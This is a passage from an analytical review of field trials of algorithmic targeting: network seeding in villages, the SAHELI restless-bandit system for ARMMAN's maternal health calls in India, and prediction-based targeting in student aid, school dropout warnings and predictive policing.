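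This last method trains two friends of a popular person, who then hears from both. It provides the reinforcement that complex contagion requires, and it doesn't need a full map of the network. However, these advantages come from simulations and depend on the model whose predictions were wrong for two of the trial's four arms.

In India, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) asked villagers whom an outsider should speak to in order to spread news of a new loan product to the whole village. Beaman and colleagues report that the villagers named people who were central in the network, and that starting with such people improved the spread of information in work on immunisation. The method depends on villagers knowing who is good at spreading news, even if nobody has mapped their friendships. Villagers may also name people who are talkative or trusted, so these people may succeed in spreading news for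 reasons other than their position in the network.

### Friend nomination on 117 outcomes

In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) tested friend nomination again in Honduras, with 24,702 people in 176 villages. Health workers visited selected households monthly for 22 months to teach them about maternal and child health. The researchers varied the share of households selected, from none to all, and chose them at random or by friend nomination. Two years after the start, they measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices among everyone in the villages, including people in households that received no visits.

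For each outcome, the researchers estimated the share of households that must be visited for a village to do as well as one where every household was visited. For the belief that fathers should accompany mothers to prenatal care, this share was 39% with random selection and 32% with friend nomination. Friend nomination required fewer households for 34 of the 117 outcomes, and the average reduction was 7.4% of a village's households (interval 5.1% to 9.7%).

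The villages had about 57 participating households on average, so 7.4% is about four households. Random selection could therefore match friend nomination by seeding a few more households, which is consistent with the theorem on random seeding. But each extra household would need 22 visits, while asking for a friend's name takes little effort.

These are intention-to-treat figures, so every selected household counts as treated. When Airoldi and Christakis counted only households that received at least 15 of the 22 visits, friend nomination did better on 93 outcomes, but the average saving fell to 2.9%.

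Ties between the two methods are a likely reason for the change. The trial used only six levels of coverage between none and all, so both methods often needed the same assigned share of households. Both needed 32%, for instance, to shift the belief that women should be at least 18 when they have their first child. Small differences in delivery can break such ties. Each method might select 30% of households and produce equal results, while 27% of households receive 15 visits under random selection and 24% do under friend nomination. The methods would tie on the share assigned, but friend nomination would appear to need 3 percentage points fewer households on the share that received the visits. Many small differences like this would raise the number of outcomes on which friend nomination leads and lower its average saving.

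Counting households by delivery also loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides, and it treats a household that received 14 visits as if it had received none. A programme deciding how many households to enrol should rely on the intention-to-treat analysis.

Both analyses treat partial coverage as equal to full coverage when their results are not statistically distinguishable. This test is lenient, because any level of coverage should pass it if the lessons had no effect. Airoldi and Christakis detected an effect on the visited households for only 33 outcomes. Friend nomination was more efficient for 12 of these, with a larger average saving of 12.3%. Its other 22 successes, out of 34, were on outcomes with no detectable direct effect, so those savings may mean little.

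Seeding theory mainly concerns people who receive no visits. For them, the average saving across 113 outcomes was 1.5%, or less than one household in an average village. The saving was larger when few households received visits. Friend nomination tended to help more with outcomes that were easier to change, which fits the earlier difference between vitamins and chlorine. However, the correlation across all 117 outcomes was only 0.20.

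### How the lessons changed village networks

A simulation that chooses seeds from a map of a network normally assumes that the network stays the same while the message spreads. Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks*, tested this assumption in 110 villages from the same Honduran trial. They asked residents whom they would go to for health advice and who came to them for it, before and after the 22 months of lessons.

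Even in villages without lessons, only 64% of health-advice ties were still present at the second survey. Some of this change may come from people forgetting to name a contact, but a map made before the programme would be unreliable either way.

The lessons then changed the network further. In villages where 5% to 30% of households were selected, people who received lessons lost about 13% of their health-advice ties relative to the trend in villages without lessons. Ties between people who received lessons and people who did not were particularly likely to disappear. The reported odds ratios imply that a tie had about a 57% chance of lasting if only the person seeking advice had received lessons, 53% if only the adviser had, and 72% if both had.

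Papamichalis and colleagues suggest that people who received lessons became more self-reliant or more selective about whom they trusted. Fewer requests for advice could also indicate success, if the information had already spread. In villages where at least half the households were selected, people who received lessons gained ties instead. Friendships and financial ties changed too, although the networks' overall structure changed little.

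Among people who received no lessons in the low-coverage villages, those who initially had a tie to someone who received them lost 54% of their ties relative to the comparison villages, and those without such a tie gained 9%. The 54% figure is probably misleading, because people with many ties are more likely to know someone who receives lessons and also have more ties to lose. The average change across the two groups, weighted by their size, is about −5%. This is the study's estimate for everyone who received no lessons, and it is not statistically significant.

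The losses among people who did receive lessons are harder to dismiss, because the researchers selected households at random. These losses occurred when a small share of the population was taught, and seeding algorithms usually choose a small share too. If training makes seeds less likely to exchange advice with others, a simulation on the original map will overestimate how far they spread it. The effect on a method's advantage over the baseline is less clear, because the baseline's seeds may lose ties too. Papamichalis and colleagues studied only villages that did not use friend nomination, so they could not compare it with random selection.

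### Field advantages in the village trials

The table gives differences in percentage points. The trials measured different outcomes against different baselines, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

| Trial | Method and baseline | Outcome | Field advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nominated friends against random seeds | Vitamin tickets redeemed | +8.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | Nominated friends against random seeds | Chlorine tickets redeemed | −1.1, not significant |
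| Kim and colleagues | Most connected against random seeds | Vitamin tickets redeemed | −5.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | Most connected against random seeds | Chlorine tickets redeemed | +0.3, not significant |
| Beaman and colleagues | Two central seeds against extension workers' choice | Farmers adopting, year 2 | +3.6 (0.5 to 6.7) |
| Beaman and colleagues | Two central seeds against extension workers' choice | Farmers adopting, year 3 | +3.6 (−1.5 to 8.7) |
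| Beaman and colleagues | Two central seeds against extension workers' choice | Villages with any adopter, year 3 | +30 (11 to 50) |
| Airoldi and Christakis | Nominated against random households | Share of households needing visits | 7.4 fewer, on 34 of 117 outcomes |

Choosing seeds by their place in the network can help, but no single rule worked best everywhere. Well-connected seeds did best for pit planting in Malawi and worst for vitamins in Honduras. Complex contagion could explain this if it applied to pit planting and chlorine but not to vitamins. In that case, the most connected seeds should also have done best for chlorine in Honduras, but they did no better than random ones. The limit of four tickets per seed may have hidden an advantage, or the explanation may be wrong.

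The Malawi trial compared seeds chosen by simulation with seeds chosen by experts, but not with random seeds or nominated friends. It therefore doesn't show whether the simulation was worth its cost, or whether asking a few villagers for names would have worked as well.

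## Scheduling health calls to mothers in India: one system, several trials

Choosing which mothers to phone each week should suit optimisation better than choosing seeds in a village. The effect of a call shows within weeks, the phone system records it automatically, and the choice doesn't require a map of friendships or a theory of how people influence one another. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, and a team of researchers mostly from Google and Harvard tested a system for making this choice in several trials between 2021 and 2024.

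ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers a short automated voice message each week. About 90% of these women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone mothers to encourage them to keep listening, but there are many thousands of mothers and the workers can make only a few hundred calls a week. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, the system that picks which mothers to call.

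### Four probabilities for each mother

SAHELI models the programme as a restless bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and "restless" means that each machine's state changes even when nobody plays it. Here each mother is one machine. Each week she is either listening, meaning she heard more than 30 seconds of at least one message, or not listening, and the programme either calls her or does not.

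Her behaviour then depends on four probabilities, her chances of listening next week for each combination of current state and action. The programme scores one point for each mother who listens in a week and tries to maximise its points over time within its weekly limit of calls.

Finding the best plan is impractical, because 1,000 mothers have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of states. In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that scores each mother separately. Suppose the programme earned a bonus for every week it did not call a particular mother. Her score, called the Whittle index, is the smallest bonus that would make not calling her as good as calling her. Each week, the programme calls the mothers with the highest indices.

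The index has a simple formula if calls have no effect on mothers who are already listening and later weeks count as much as earlier ones. (The trials gave later weeks slightly less weight.) For a mother who has stopped listening, let p be her chance of listening next week without a call and a her chance with one. Let e be the chance that she carries on without a call once she is listening. If she listens this week, she is more likely to listen next week by e − p, and the week after by (e − p)². The total value of getting her to listen is therefore

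1 + (e − p) + (e − p)² + … = 1 / (1 − (e − p)).

A call raises her chance of listening by a − p, so her index is

W = (a − p) / (1 − (e − p)).

Take two mothers, Meera and Sunita, who have both stopped listening.

| | Listens next week without a call (p) | Listens next week with a call (a) | Carries on once listening (e) | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meera | 5% | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |
| Sunita | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.75 |

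The programme should call Sunita rather than Meera. A call would add an average of 0.75 weeks of listening for Sunita but only 0.14 for Meera, even though Meera is at higher risk of staying away.

The index also counts benefits beyond next week. Suppose a third mother, Priya, has a 50% chance of listening without a call, an 85% chance with one, and a 60% chance of continuing once she is listening. A call raises her chance next week by 35 percentage points, more than Sunita's 30, but her index is only 0.39 because she would probably have come back soon anyway. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated a population that mixed mothers who return by themselves with mothers who may leave for good. Planning only for the following week did worse than picking mothers at random. They built this example to expose the weakness, so it doesn't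 show how often the problem occurs.

In practice nobody knows the four probabilities. The effect of a call is particularly hard to estimate because most mothers never receive one. Mate and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed when nobody called them, and pooled the data on calls within each cluster. They then predicted each new mother's cluster from her registration details, such as age, education and income.

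### The first trial, April 2021

Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three equal groups. In the first, health workers called the mothers with the highest Whittle indices. In the second, they called the same number of mothers in rotation, starting with those who had enrolled first. The third group received no calls unless a mother asked for one. Health workers made about 225 calls a week to each of the first two groups for seven weeks, enough to reach 20% of the mothers in each.

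The researchers counted "engagement drops" by subtracting the number of mothers listening each week from the number listening just before the trial, then adding up the seven weekly results. Compared with the group without calls, which had 1,944 drops, the Whittle group had 622 fewer and the rotation group had 101 fewer.

| Comparison | Reduction in engagement drops | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Whittle index against no calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
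| Rotation against no calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Whittle index against rotation | 28.3% | 0.098 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The difference from no calls is just significant at the usual 5% level. The difference from rotation, which measures the value of optimising, is not, although Mate and colleagues count it as significant at the 10% level. The 95% intervals, calculated from the p-values, run from about 1% to 63% fewer drops compared with no calls, and from 5% more to 62% fewer compared with rotation.

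In the first week, every call in the Whittle group went to a mother who was not listening, while 36% of the rotation group's calls went to mothers who already were. Of the non-listeners called that week, 31.2% in the Whittle group were listening by week seven, compared with 13.7% in the rotation group. But the two methods called different kinds of mothers, and some of those the algorithm picked may have been more likely to start listening again without a call.

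The result also depends heavily on where the groups started. Just before the trial, 3,571 mothers were listening in the Whittle group and 3,661 in the group without calls, a chance difference of 90. The outcome compares each group's listening with its starting number every week, so this difference counts again each week. If the two groups had listened equally from the first week on, the Whittle group would still have been credited with preventing 7 × 90 = 630 drops. The reported figure was 622. For the rotation group, which started 14 behind, the same calculation gives 98, and the reported figure was 101. On the published figures, the mothers in each group listened for about 23,680 weeks in total during the trial, with almost no difference between the three groups.

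Subtracting the starting numbers is reasonable if those 90 mothers would otherwise have stayed away throughout. If some had only missed a week, they would have returned without any calls, but their return would still count as an effect of the algorithm. If half of the starting difference would have lasted without the calls, the reduction in drops falls from 32% to about 16% and is probably no longer significant. The published regression adjusted for registration details, but not for whether a mother was listening at the start.

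### Two trials without a significant gain

The team ran the system again in January and May 2022. Verma, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation*, report that neither trial found a significant reduction in drops compared with no calls, and try to explain why.

| | April 2021 | January 2022 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers | 23,003 | 44,000 | 15,000 |
| Length | 7 weeks | 5 weeks | not given |
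| Significant gain over no calls | yes | no | no |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.382 | 0.451 | 0.345 |
| Average error in ranking the top 200 mothers | 0.436 | 0.495 | 0.486 |

Some decline was to be expected. When a trial only just reaches significance, chance is more likely to have raised its result than lowered it, since a lowered result would have missed the threshold. The training data also changed. The first model learned from records of a 2020 study in which no bandit had planned the calls, while each later model learned from records of the trial before it. If those records included calls that the bandit had chosen, they would contain little information about the kinds of mothers it tended to pass over.

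Verma and colleagues first checked whether less accurate predictions of the four probabilities explained the weaker results. The January 2022 trial had the largest prediction error, but the May 2022 trial had the smallest and still did worse than the April 2021 trial.

A model can predict more accurately than another and still choose worse, because the index depends mainly on how much a call changes the chance of listening. Sunita's true chances of listening are 20% without a call and 50% with one. Suppose one model predicts 30% and 60%, which are both 10 points too high but differ by the right amount. A second model predicts 25% and 45%. Each figure is 5 points out, but the predicted effect of a call is a third too small. If both models have the correct value of e, 80%, the first gives her an index of 0.60 and the second 0.44. The true value is 0.75.

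Verma and colleagues therefore measured errors in ranking instead. For each of the 200 mothers the model ranked highest, they compared the predicted rank with an "observed" rank, calculated from how mothers behaved during the trial. Each mother's error is the distance between the two ranks, divided by the total number of mothers.

Random ranking scores about 0.5 on this measure. Put all the mothers on a line from 0 (the best to call) to 1 (the worst). If the prediction is worthless, a mother predicted to be at position x could really be anywhere on the line with equal probability. She is below x with probability x, at an average distance of x/2, and above it with probability 1 − x, at an average distance of (1 − x)/2. Her expected error is

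x²/2 + (1 − x)²/2 = 1/2 − x + x².

The top 200 of many thousands of mothers all have x close to 0, so their expected error is close to 1/2. Averaged over the top k of n mothers, it is almost exactly 1/2 − k/(2n) + k²/(3n²), or between 0.493 and 0.497 in these trials. Verma and colleagues also show that a random ranking's score has a standard deviation of at most about 0.02. The model's ranking was 2.9 standard deviations better than random in April 2021, but 0.1 and 0.3 better in January and May 2022, so in both 2022 trials it picked mothers about as well as random selection would have.

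The ranking errors put the trials in the same order as their results, but three trials are very few for this conclusion. Three items can be ordered in six ways, so an irrelevant measure would match by luck one time in six. The two 2022 trials barely differ in ranking error, and if they count as a tie, the only match left is that April 2021 stands apart, which would happen by luck one time in three. Verma and colleagues also chose this measure after considering several others, although they give good reasons for rejecting those. The observed ranks are partly guesswork, because more than 80% of the mothers never received a call and the researchers had to infer the effect of calling them from similar mothers.

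### Training a model on the decisions it leads to

If errors matter only when they change who gets a call, a model could be trained to avoid those errors in particular. The older approach, two-stage learning, fits the probabilities to past behaviour as accurately as possible for all mothers, then calculates the indices. Decision-focused learning instead adjusts the model to improve the estimated result of the calls it would recommend.

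Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, made this practical for hundreds of mothers. In each round of training, a neural network predicts the four probabilities from registration details, and the program calculates the indices and works out whom to call. It then estimates from past records how much listening this policy would have produced, giving more weight to weeks in which the actual calls resembled the recommended ones. Finally, it changes the network's weights w in the direction that increases the estimate J. The chain rule gives that direction:

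dJ/dw = dJ/dπ × dπ/dW × dW/dP × dP/dw,

where P stands for the predicted probabilities, W for the indices and π for the calling policy.

The factor dW/dP measures how much an error in a probability changes the index. In the simplified formula, raising Sunita's chance of listening if she gets a call by one percentage point raises her index by 0.025, while raising her chance of listening without a call by one point lowers it by about 0.04. Wang and colleagues showed how to calculate these effects in general by writing the index as the solution to a set of linear equations.

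The factor dπ/dW caused a different problem. A small change in a mother's index usually has no effect on who gets called, unless it moves her above another mother and she takes that mother's place on the list. Training by small steps cannot handle these jumps, so during training Wang and colleagues replaced the strict list with a probability of being called that rises smoothly with each mother's index.

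Decision-focused learning was tested on records from the rotation group of the April 2021 trial, in sets of 639 mothers with 18 calls a week. Over seven weeks, the 126 calls it chose led to an estimated 50 more messages heard than making no calls. Calls chosen by two-stage learning led to only about 15 more, no better than choosing mothers at random.

### The trial with 9,000 mothers

In 2022 the team compared the two kinds of training in the field, as Verma, Mate and colleagues report in *Case Study*. They divided 9,000 mothers into three equal groups, this time with the same share of mothers listening in each group at the start. For six weeks, health workers made 300 calls a week in each of two groups, using decision-focused learning in one and two-stage learning in the other. The third group received no calls. The researchers followed all three groups for another four weeks.

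| Training | Drops prevented, against no calls | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | 560 | 31% | 0.024 |
| Two-stage | 181 | 10% | 0.48 |

This result is better evidence than the first trial's that calls can keep mothers listening, because it cannot be due to the starting numbers. It came from the fourth trial of a two-stage system. Of the three earlier trials, only the first found a significant gain.

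As with the HIV trial in Los Angeles, one significant result and one non-significant result do not establish that the two methods differ. Verma and colleagues give no p-value for the direct comparison of drops, but it can be estimated from their other figures. The comparison of each method with making no calls has a standard error of about 0.085 drops per mother, and with groups of equal size the direct comparison should have about the same. The difference of 379 drops is 0.126 per mother, which gives a p-value of about 0.14 and a 95% confidence interval from about 120 more drops to 880 fewer with decision-focused learning. Decision-focused learning was probably better, but the difference could be due to chance.

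The paper does report a significant difference in how much the mothers listened. Mothers in the decision-focused group listened to 17 seconds more of each message in the two weeks after a call than in the two weeks before, compared with 7 seconds more in the two-stage group. But the two models chose different mothers, and if one tends to pick mothers whose listening has temporarily dropped, its group will improve more even if the calls have no effect.

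As expected, the decision-focused model was less accurate than the two-stage model across all mothers (average error 0.31 against 0.25) but slightly more accurate for those who would have benefited most (0.35 against 0.37). Based on the mothers' behaviour during the trial, about 41% of those at the top of its list belonged there, compared with 22% for the two-stage model.

In simulation, decision-focused learning led to about 28 more messages heard per 100 calls than the other kind of training. In the field, it prevented 21 more drops per 100 calls, a gap of 7 between simulation and field. This estimate is rough because the two outcomes are similar but not identical, and the simulation covered a shorter period. The field figure could also be anywhere from −7 to 49, so the gap could be well above or below zero. Still, the simulated lead was close to the observed one, and these results show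 no sign that most of the simulated advantage disappeared.

### Whether the mothers who listened were those who needed to

Listening is a proxy for ARMMAN's goal of healthier mothers and babies. An earlier trial of the automated messages, listed in ARMMAN's *Research, Monitoring and Evaluation Model*, gives some reason to expect the two to be linked. It found better infant care and maternal knowledge among mothers in Mumbai's slums, but it was only partly randomised and tested the messages rather than the phone calls.

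The mothers most likely to respond to a call may also be those who need the information least. ARMMAN scores a mother's risk by adding one point each for little education, low income and not owning the phone, and has found that the score closely tracks eventual health outcomes. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) reports that a large share of the mothers health workers were calling had a score of 0 or 1. These mothers had other sources of help, so the calls achieved little for them. In a simulation with hand-written rewards, 388 of 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of ever receiving a call, compared with 7 under rewards learned by the researchers' algorithm.

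### From listening to taking supplements

A first attempt to measure health effects was inconclusive. Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, enrolled 60,464 mothers and used decision-focused learning to choose whom to call from November 2022. Calls raised listening by 7.4 seconds per message over the next 12 messages (p < 0.001). The researchers then asked high-risk mothers 20 questions about health and the programme. Their main analysis compared 218 mothers whose listening had risen after the call with 218 similar mothers from the control group. This biased the comparison in favour of the calls, because only the called mothers were selected for improvement. Even so, total scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.13).

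Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, tried again with clearer questions. They randomly assigned 34,453 mothers from three monthly enrolment cohorts to a treatment group or a control group. The algorithm chose 4,495 mothers in the treatment group to call in early 2024, and listed the 4,495 in the control group whom it would have called. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* developed this approach to reduce noise in such trials. Interviewers who did not know which group each mother was in later surveyed 701 of the mothers chosen for calls and 850 of those on the control list, all of whom had given birth after the calls.

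The main results come from the first two cohorts. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

| Answer | No calls | Calls | Difference in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 6.2 (0.5 to 11.9) | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 4.9 (−0.7 to 10.5) | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 7.0 (1.9 to 12.1) | 0.008 |

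An extra 6 mothers in every 100 taking calcium would be a worthwhile gain from one phone call. Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three differences as significant, but the one for iron misses the usual threshold. They also list results for 22 questions. If calls had no effect on any of the answers and the questions were independent, the chance of at least two p-values below 0.05 would still be 30%. The strictest common correction for 22 tests requires a p-value below about 0.002, which none of the results reaches.

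Dasgupta and colleagues treat the birth-weight result as a sign that mothers knew more about their babies' health, but 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight. The score counted answers of 2.5 kg or more as correct, so it mostly measured how heavy the babies were. The calls may have helped mothers have heavier babies, or the groups may have differed in other ways.

One such difference came from the design. Among the mothers selected for calls, the survey covered only the 77% who had answered the health worker, while the control group had no equivalent filter. Mothers who answer calls may also be more likely to follow health advice. The researchers matched mothers on their Whittle indices, but this balances willingness to answer the phone between the groups only as far as the index reflects it.

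By a rough calculation, this could account for almost half of the 6.2-point difference if 23% of the surveyed control mothers would not have answered a call and only 15% of these took calcium. The rate among the other control mothers would then be about 27%. To account for the whole difference, the rate among those who would not have answered would have to be about 3%, which is unlikely, particularly because every control mother in the comparison had answered the survey call.

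The third cohort, which included more than a third of the mothers enrolled, showed no significant difference in the survey. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that its mothers already listened more, even without calls, and so had less to gain. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results.

Comparing calls with no calls also cannot separate the effect of the calls from the effect of choosing the right mothers to call. If health workers had called the same number of mothers at random, supplement use might have risen just as much. The 2025 study, the 2024 study and the trial with 9,000 mothers all lacked a group called at random. Most of the evidence that the algorithm chooses better than a simple rule therefore comes from April 2021, when a third of the first week's calls under rotation went to mothers who were already listening. A rule that rotated only through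 mothers who had stopped listening would have been harder to beat.

### The project's position in 2025

ARMMAN put SAHELI into regular use in April 2022, between the two trials that found no significant gain, and later switched it to decision-focused learning. Each week, the system produced a list of mothers and sent it to health workers through a mobile app. By the time the project ended in summer 2025, it had served more than 350,000 mothers.

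In their summary of the five years, Verma and colleagues present the April 2021 trial, the trial with 9,000 mothers and the supplement study as successes. They cite the 2023 analysis of the January and May 2022 trials but do not discuss those trials' weak results. Researchers have since adapted restless bandits to maternal care in Uganda, and have used language models to let health staff change a system's priorities in plain words.

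## Trials of prediction-based targeting in public services

Many public services use a model to predict who is at risk of dropping out of school, losing their home or similar, and then help the people with the highest scores. An agency can check the predictions against past records before relying on them, but that check doesn't show whether the help changes these people's outcomes or whether helping other people would have achieved more.

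### Ranking people by risk or by effect

Suppose a housing agency can help two of four tenants, and knows each tenant's chance of losing their home exactly.

| Tenant | Risk without help | Risk with help | Effect of help (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 90% | 85% | 5 |
| Omar | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Petra | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| Yusuf | 20% | 5% | 15 |

If the agency ranks tenants by risk, it helps Ines and Omar and saves 0.15 homes on average. If it ranks them by the effect of helping them, it helps Petra and Yusuf and saves 0.45. Helping two tenants picked at random would save 0.30, so the agency does worse with perfect predictions of risk than with a lottery. The reason might be that Ines owes far more rent than the agency can pay, while Petra is only a month behind.

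If r is a person's risk without help and q is their risk with it, the effect of helping is r − q. Ranking people by risk gives the same order as ranking them by effect when help removes the same fraction of everyone's risk, because the effect is then a fixed multiple of r. The rankings differ when help reduces risk least for the people at highest risk.

Agencies often rank by risk because they can estimate r from old records of people who received no help. To estimate r − q, they also need records of similar people who did receive help, ideally with the help assigned at random. An agency may also decide to help Ines first because her need is greatest, even if the help will probably fail. In that case, the number of homes saved is the wrong measure of the agency's success.

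A model's accuracy at predicting risk does not show how much it would improve an agency's results, so it does not count as a simulated advantage. For most of the systems below, there is therefore no gap between simulated and field results to calculate, and the only question is whether accurate predictions led to better outcomes.

### Reminders to renew student aid

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared the two rankings using experiments with more than 53,000 community college students in New York. Students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. The colleges texted and emailed a random selection of students to remind them to apply by a recommended deadline. In 2017, 37% of students applied by then without reminders, and the reminders raised that share by 6.4 percentage points. In 2018 they raised it by 12.1 points.

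The researchers then asked how much of the 2017 gain the colleges would have kept if they could have reminded only half the students.

| Half of students to remind | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | under a third |
| Chosen at random | half |
| Highest effect, estimated separately from students' characteristics | 68% (60% to 77%) |
| Highest effect, estimated by a simple formula from the chance of applying | about 75% (67% to 84%) |

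Choosing the students at greatest risk of missing the deadline did considerably worse than choosing at random. Many of them may have been about to leave college, and reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled.

The simple formula assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same number. If that number is 1.3, a reminder raises a 50% chance of applying to 56.5%, a gain of 6.5 percentage points. It raises a 5% chance by only 1.4 points and a 90% chance by 2.1. The formula therefore favours students whose chance of applying is near 50%.

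It did better than the more flexible method, a causal forest, because effects are hard to estimate. With 100 reminded students and 100 others, the standard error would be about 5 points for the filing rate without reminders and about 7 points for the effect, which is more than the effect itself. A causal forest repeatedly divides students into groups whose responses to the reminders seem to differ, so it can mistake chance differences for real ones. When it predicted that one student would gain 10 points more than another, the true difference was between 5.5 and 7.9 points on average, depending on the year and the data it used. The optimiser's curse would lead us to expect this overestimation.

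Athey and colleagues avoided most of that bias in the table by building each rule on nine-tenths of the students and testing it on the rest. However, they compared several rules before naming the best, which could make it look slightly better than it is. The colleges never used any of these rules to decide whom to remind, so the study cannot show whether students would have responded the same way the next year.

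The results are clear evidence that targeting by risk disappointed partly because risk was a poor proxy for the goal. Even the best rule would have raised the overall filing rate by only about 1.7 points compared with reminding a random half. Reminding everyone would have added a similar amount on top of that, and text messages are cheap.

### Warnings about school dropout in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department introduced its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year the system used more than 40 facts about each pupil and school, such as test scores, absences and family income, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It then labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk, and the department recommended that schools attend to the high-risk group first.

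Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate and fewer than 70% of those labelled high. When one pupil who graduated was compared with one who did not, the system gave the graduate the better score 80% of the time. This figure was 86% in early work on the system, so the predictions became somewhat less accurate in use but remained informative.

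To test whether the labels helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The system labelled pupils high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating was below roughly 75.5%. A pupil at 75.4% is almost the same as one at 75.6%, but only the first gets the label, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably due to the label.

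Among 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (interval −2 to 11.6), and the moderate label by an estimated 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1). An increase of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the estimates are so uncertain that the analysis would miss a true effect of that size about seven times in ten, so these results do not show that the system failed.

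The method also measures the label's effect only on pupils near the cut-off. It provides little evidence about pupils at much higher risk, for whom the same help might do more or less. It also doesn't measure the effect of having the system at all, because schools could see the scores of pupils on both sides of the cut-off.

If the true effect is small, inaccurate prediction is probably not the reason, but the data cannot distinguish between the other possible causes. Schools may have done nothing with the labels, offered help that does not work, or given effective help to pupils who could not benefit from it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department never prescribed what schools should do with a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. About two-thirds of districts regularly looked at the scores, but that does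 not mean they acted on them.

Earlier randomised trials of similar systems were no more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that began in 2014 with 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence than those without one, but there was no detectable difference in suspensions or low grades. The schools with the system also had considerable trouble implementing it.

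Perdomo and colleagues go further and argue that Wisconsin did not need individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a school, information about individual pupils added little to the prediction. They calculate that choosing pupils only by their school and district would have raised graduation by at least as much as using individual scores. This calculation assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If help works much better for some pupils, individual information could still be valuable, but it would have to be used to predict the effect of help rather than the risk of dropping out.

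The scores also misranked some groups of pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils scored around 35% and other pupils around 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups were at equal risk.

### Predicted crime in Shreveport and Philadelphia

Police departments have used similar models to target places instead of people. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) reports the results of a 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana. Three police districts received maps of the blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime in the coming month. Three others used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups could pay officers overtime to patrol the places on their maps, so the trial compared prediction with a realistic baseline.

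Over seven months, property crime fell by about 40 offences per district with predictive maps and by about 24 with ordinary maps, compared with the same months of the previous year. The difference of 16 was far from statistically significant, with an interval from 121 fewer offences to 89 more. The way the researchers paired the districts allowed only 12 possible assignments, so a test based purely on the random assignment could not have reached significance at the 5% level.

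The programme was also not carried out as planned. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree what officers would do in the predicted blocks, but the meetings never happened, and each command made up its own strategy. Overtime dropped from about 1,200 hours a month to about 400 after the first three months, as officers fell ill, took leave or preferred other work.

In the first four months, crime in the two districts under one command fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. RAND treats the drop as a lead for further research, because the analysts found it by splitting the data afterwards and crime in the two groups had sometimes diverged as much before the trial.

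The model may also have had little to add. Its predicted blocks barely changed from month to month, and officers looking at a new map said they already knew where the trouble was. Even an accurate model has no advantage over a baseline if both pick the same places. The trial cannot distinguish this explanation from poor delivery, an ineffective style of patrol, or a real benefit too small to detect.

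In a larger trial, reported in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. Each day, commercial software picked the three 500-by-500-foot squares in each district with the highest predicted crime for an eight-hour shift.

- In the first group, supervisors told officers about the squares at the start of the shift.
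- The second also had a marked police car that patrolled only those squares.
- The third had an unmarked car instead.
- The fourth carried on as usual, without the software or an extra car.

During a three-month phase aimed at property crime, the districts with marked cars had 31% fewer offences than expected in and around the predicted squares, with a confidence interval from 73% fewer to 78% more. Ratcliffe and colleagues report a p-value of 0.208, but their interval implies a p-value of about 0.4 on the usual two-sided test. The other two groups had slightly more crime than the districts that carried on as usual. In a second phase, aimed at violent crime, none of the patrols showed a benefit.

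The software found places with more crime. In the comparison districts, the squares it selected and their immediate surroundings covered about 7% of the area and had 14% of the property crime. Ratcliffe and colleagues measured the software's accuracy only in those districts, because patrols in the other districts might have prevented the crimes it predicted, making correct predictions look wrong.

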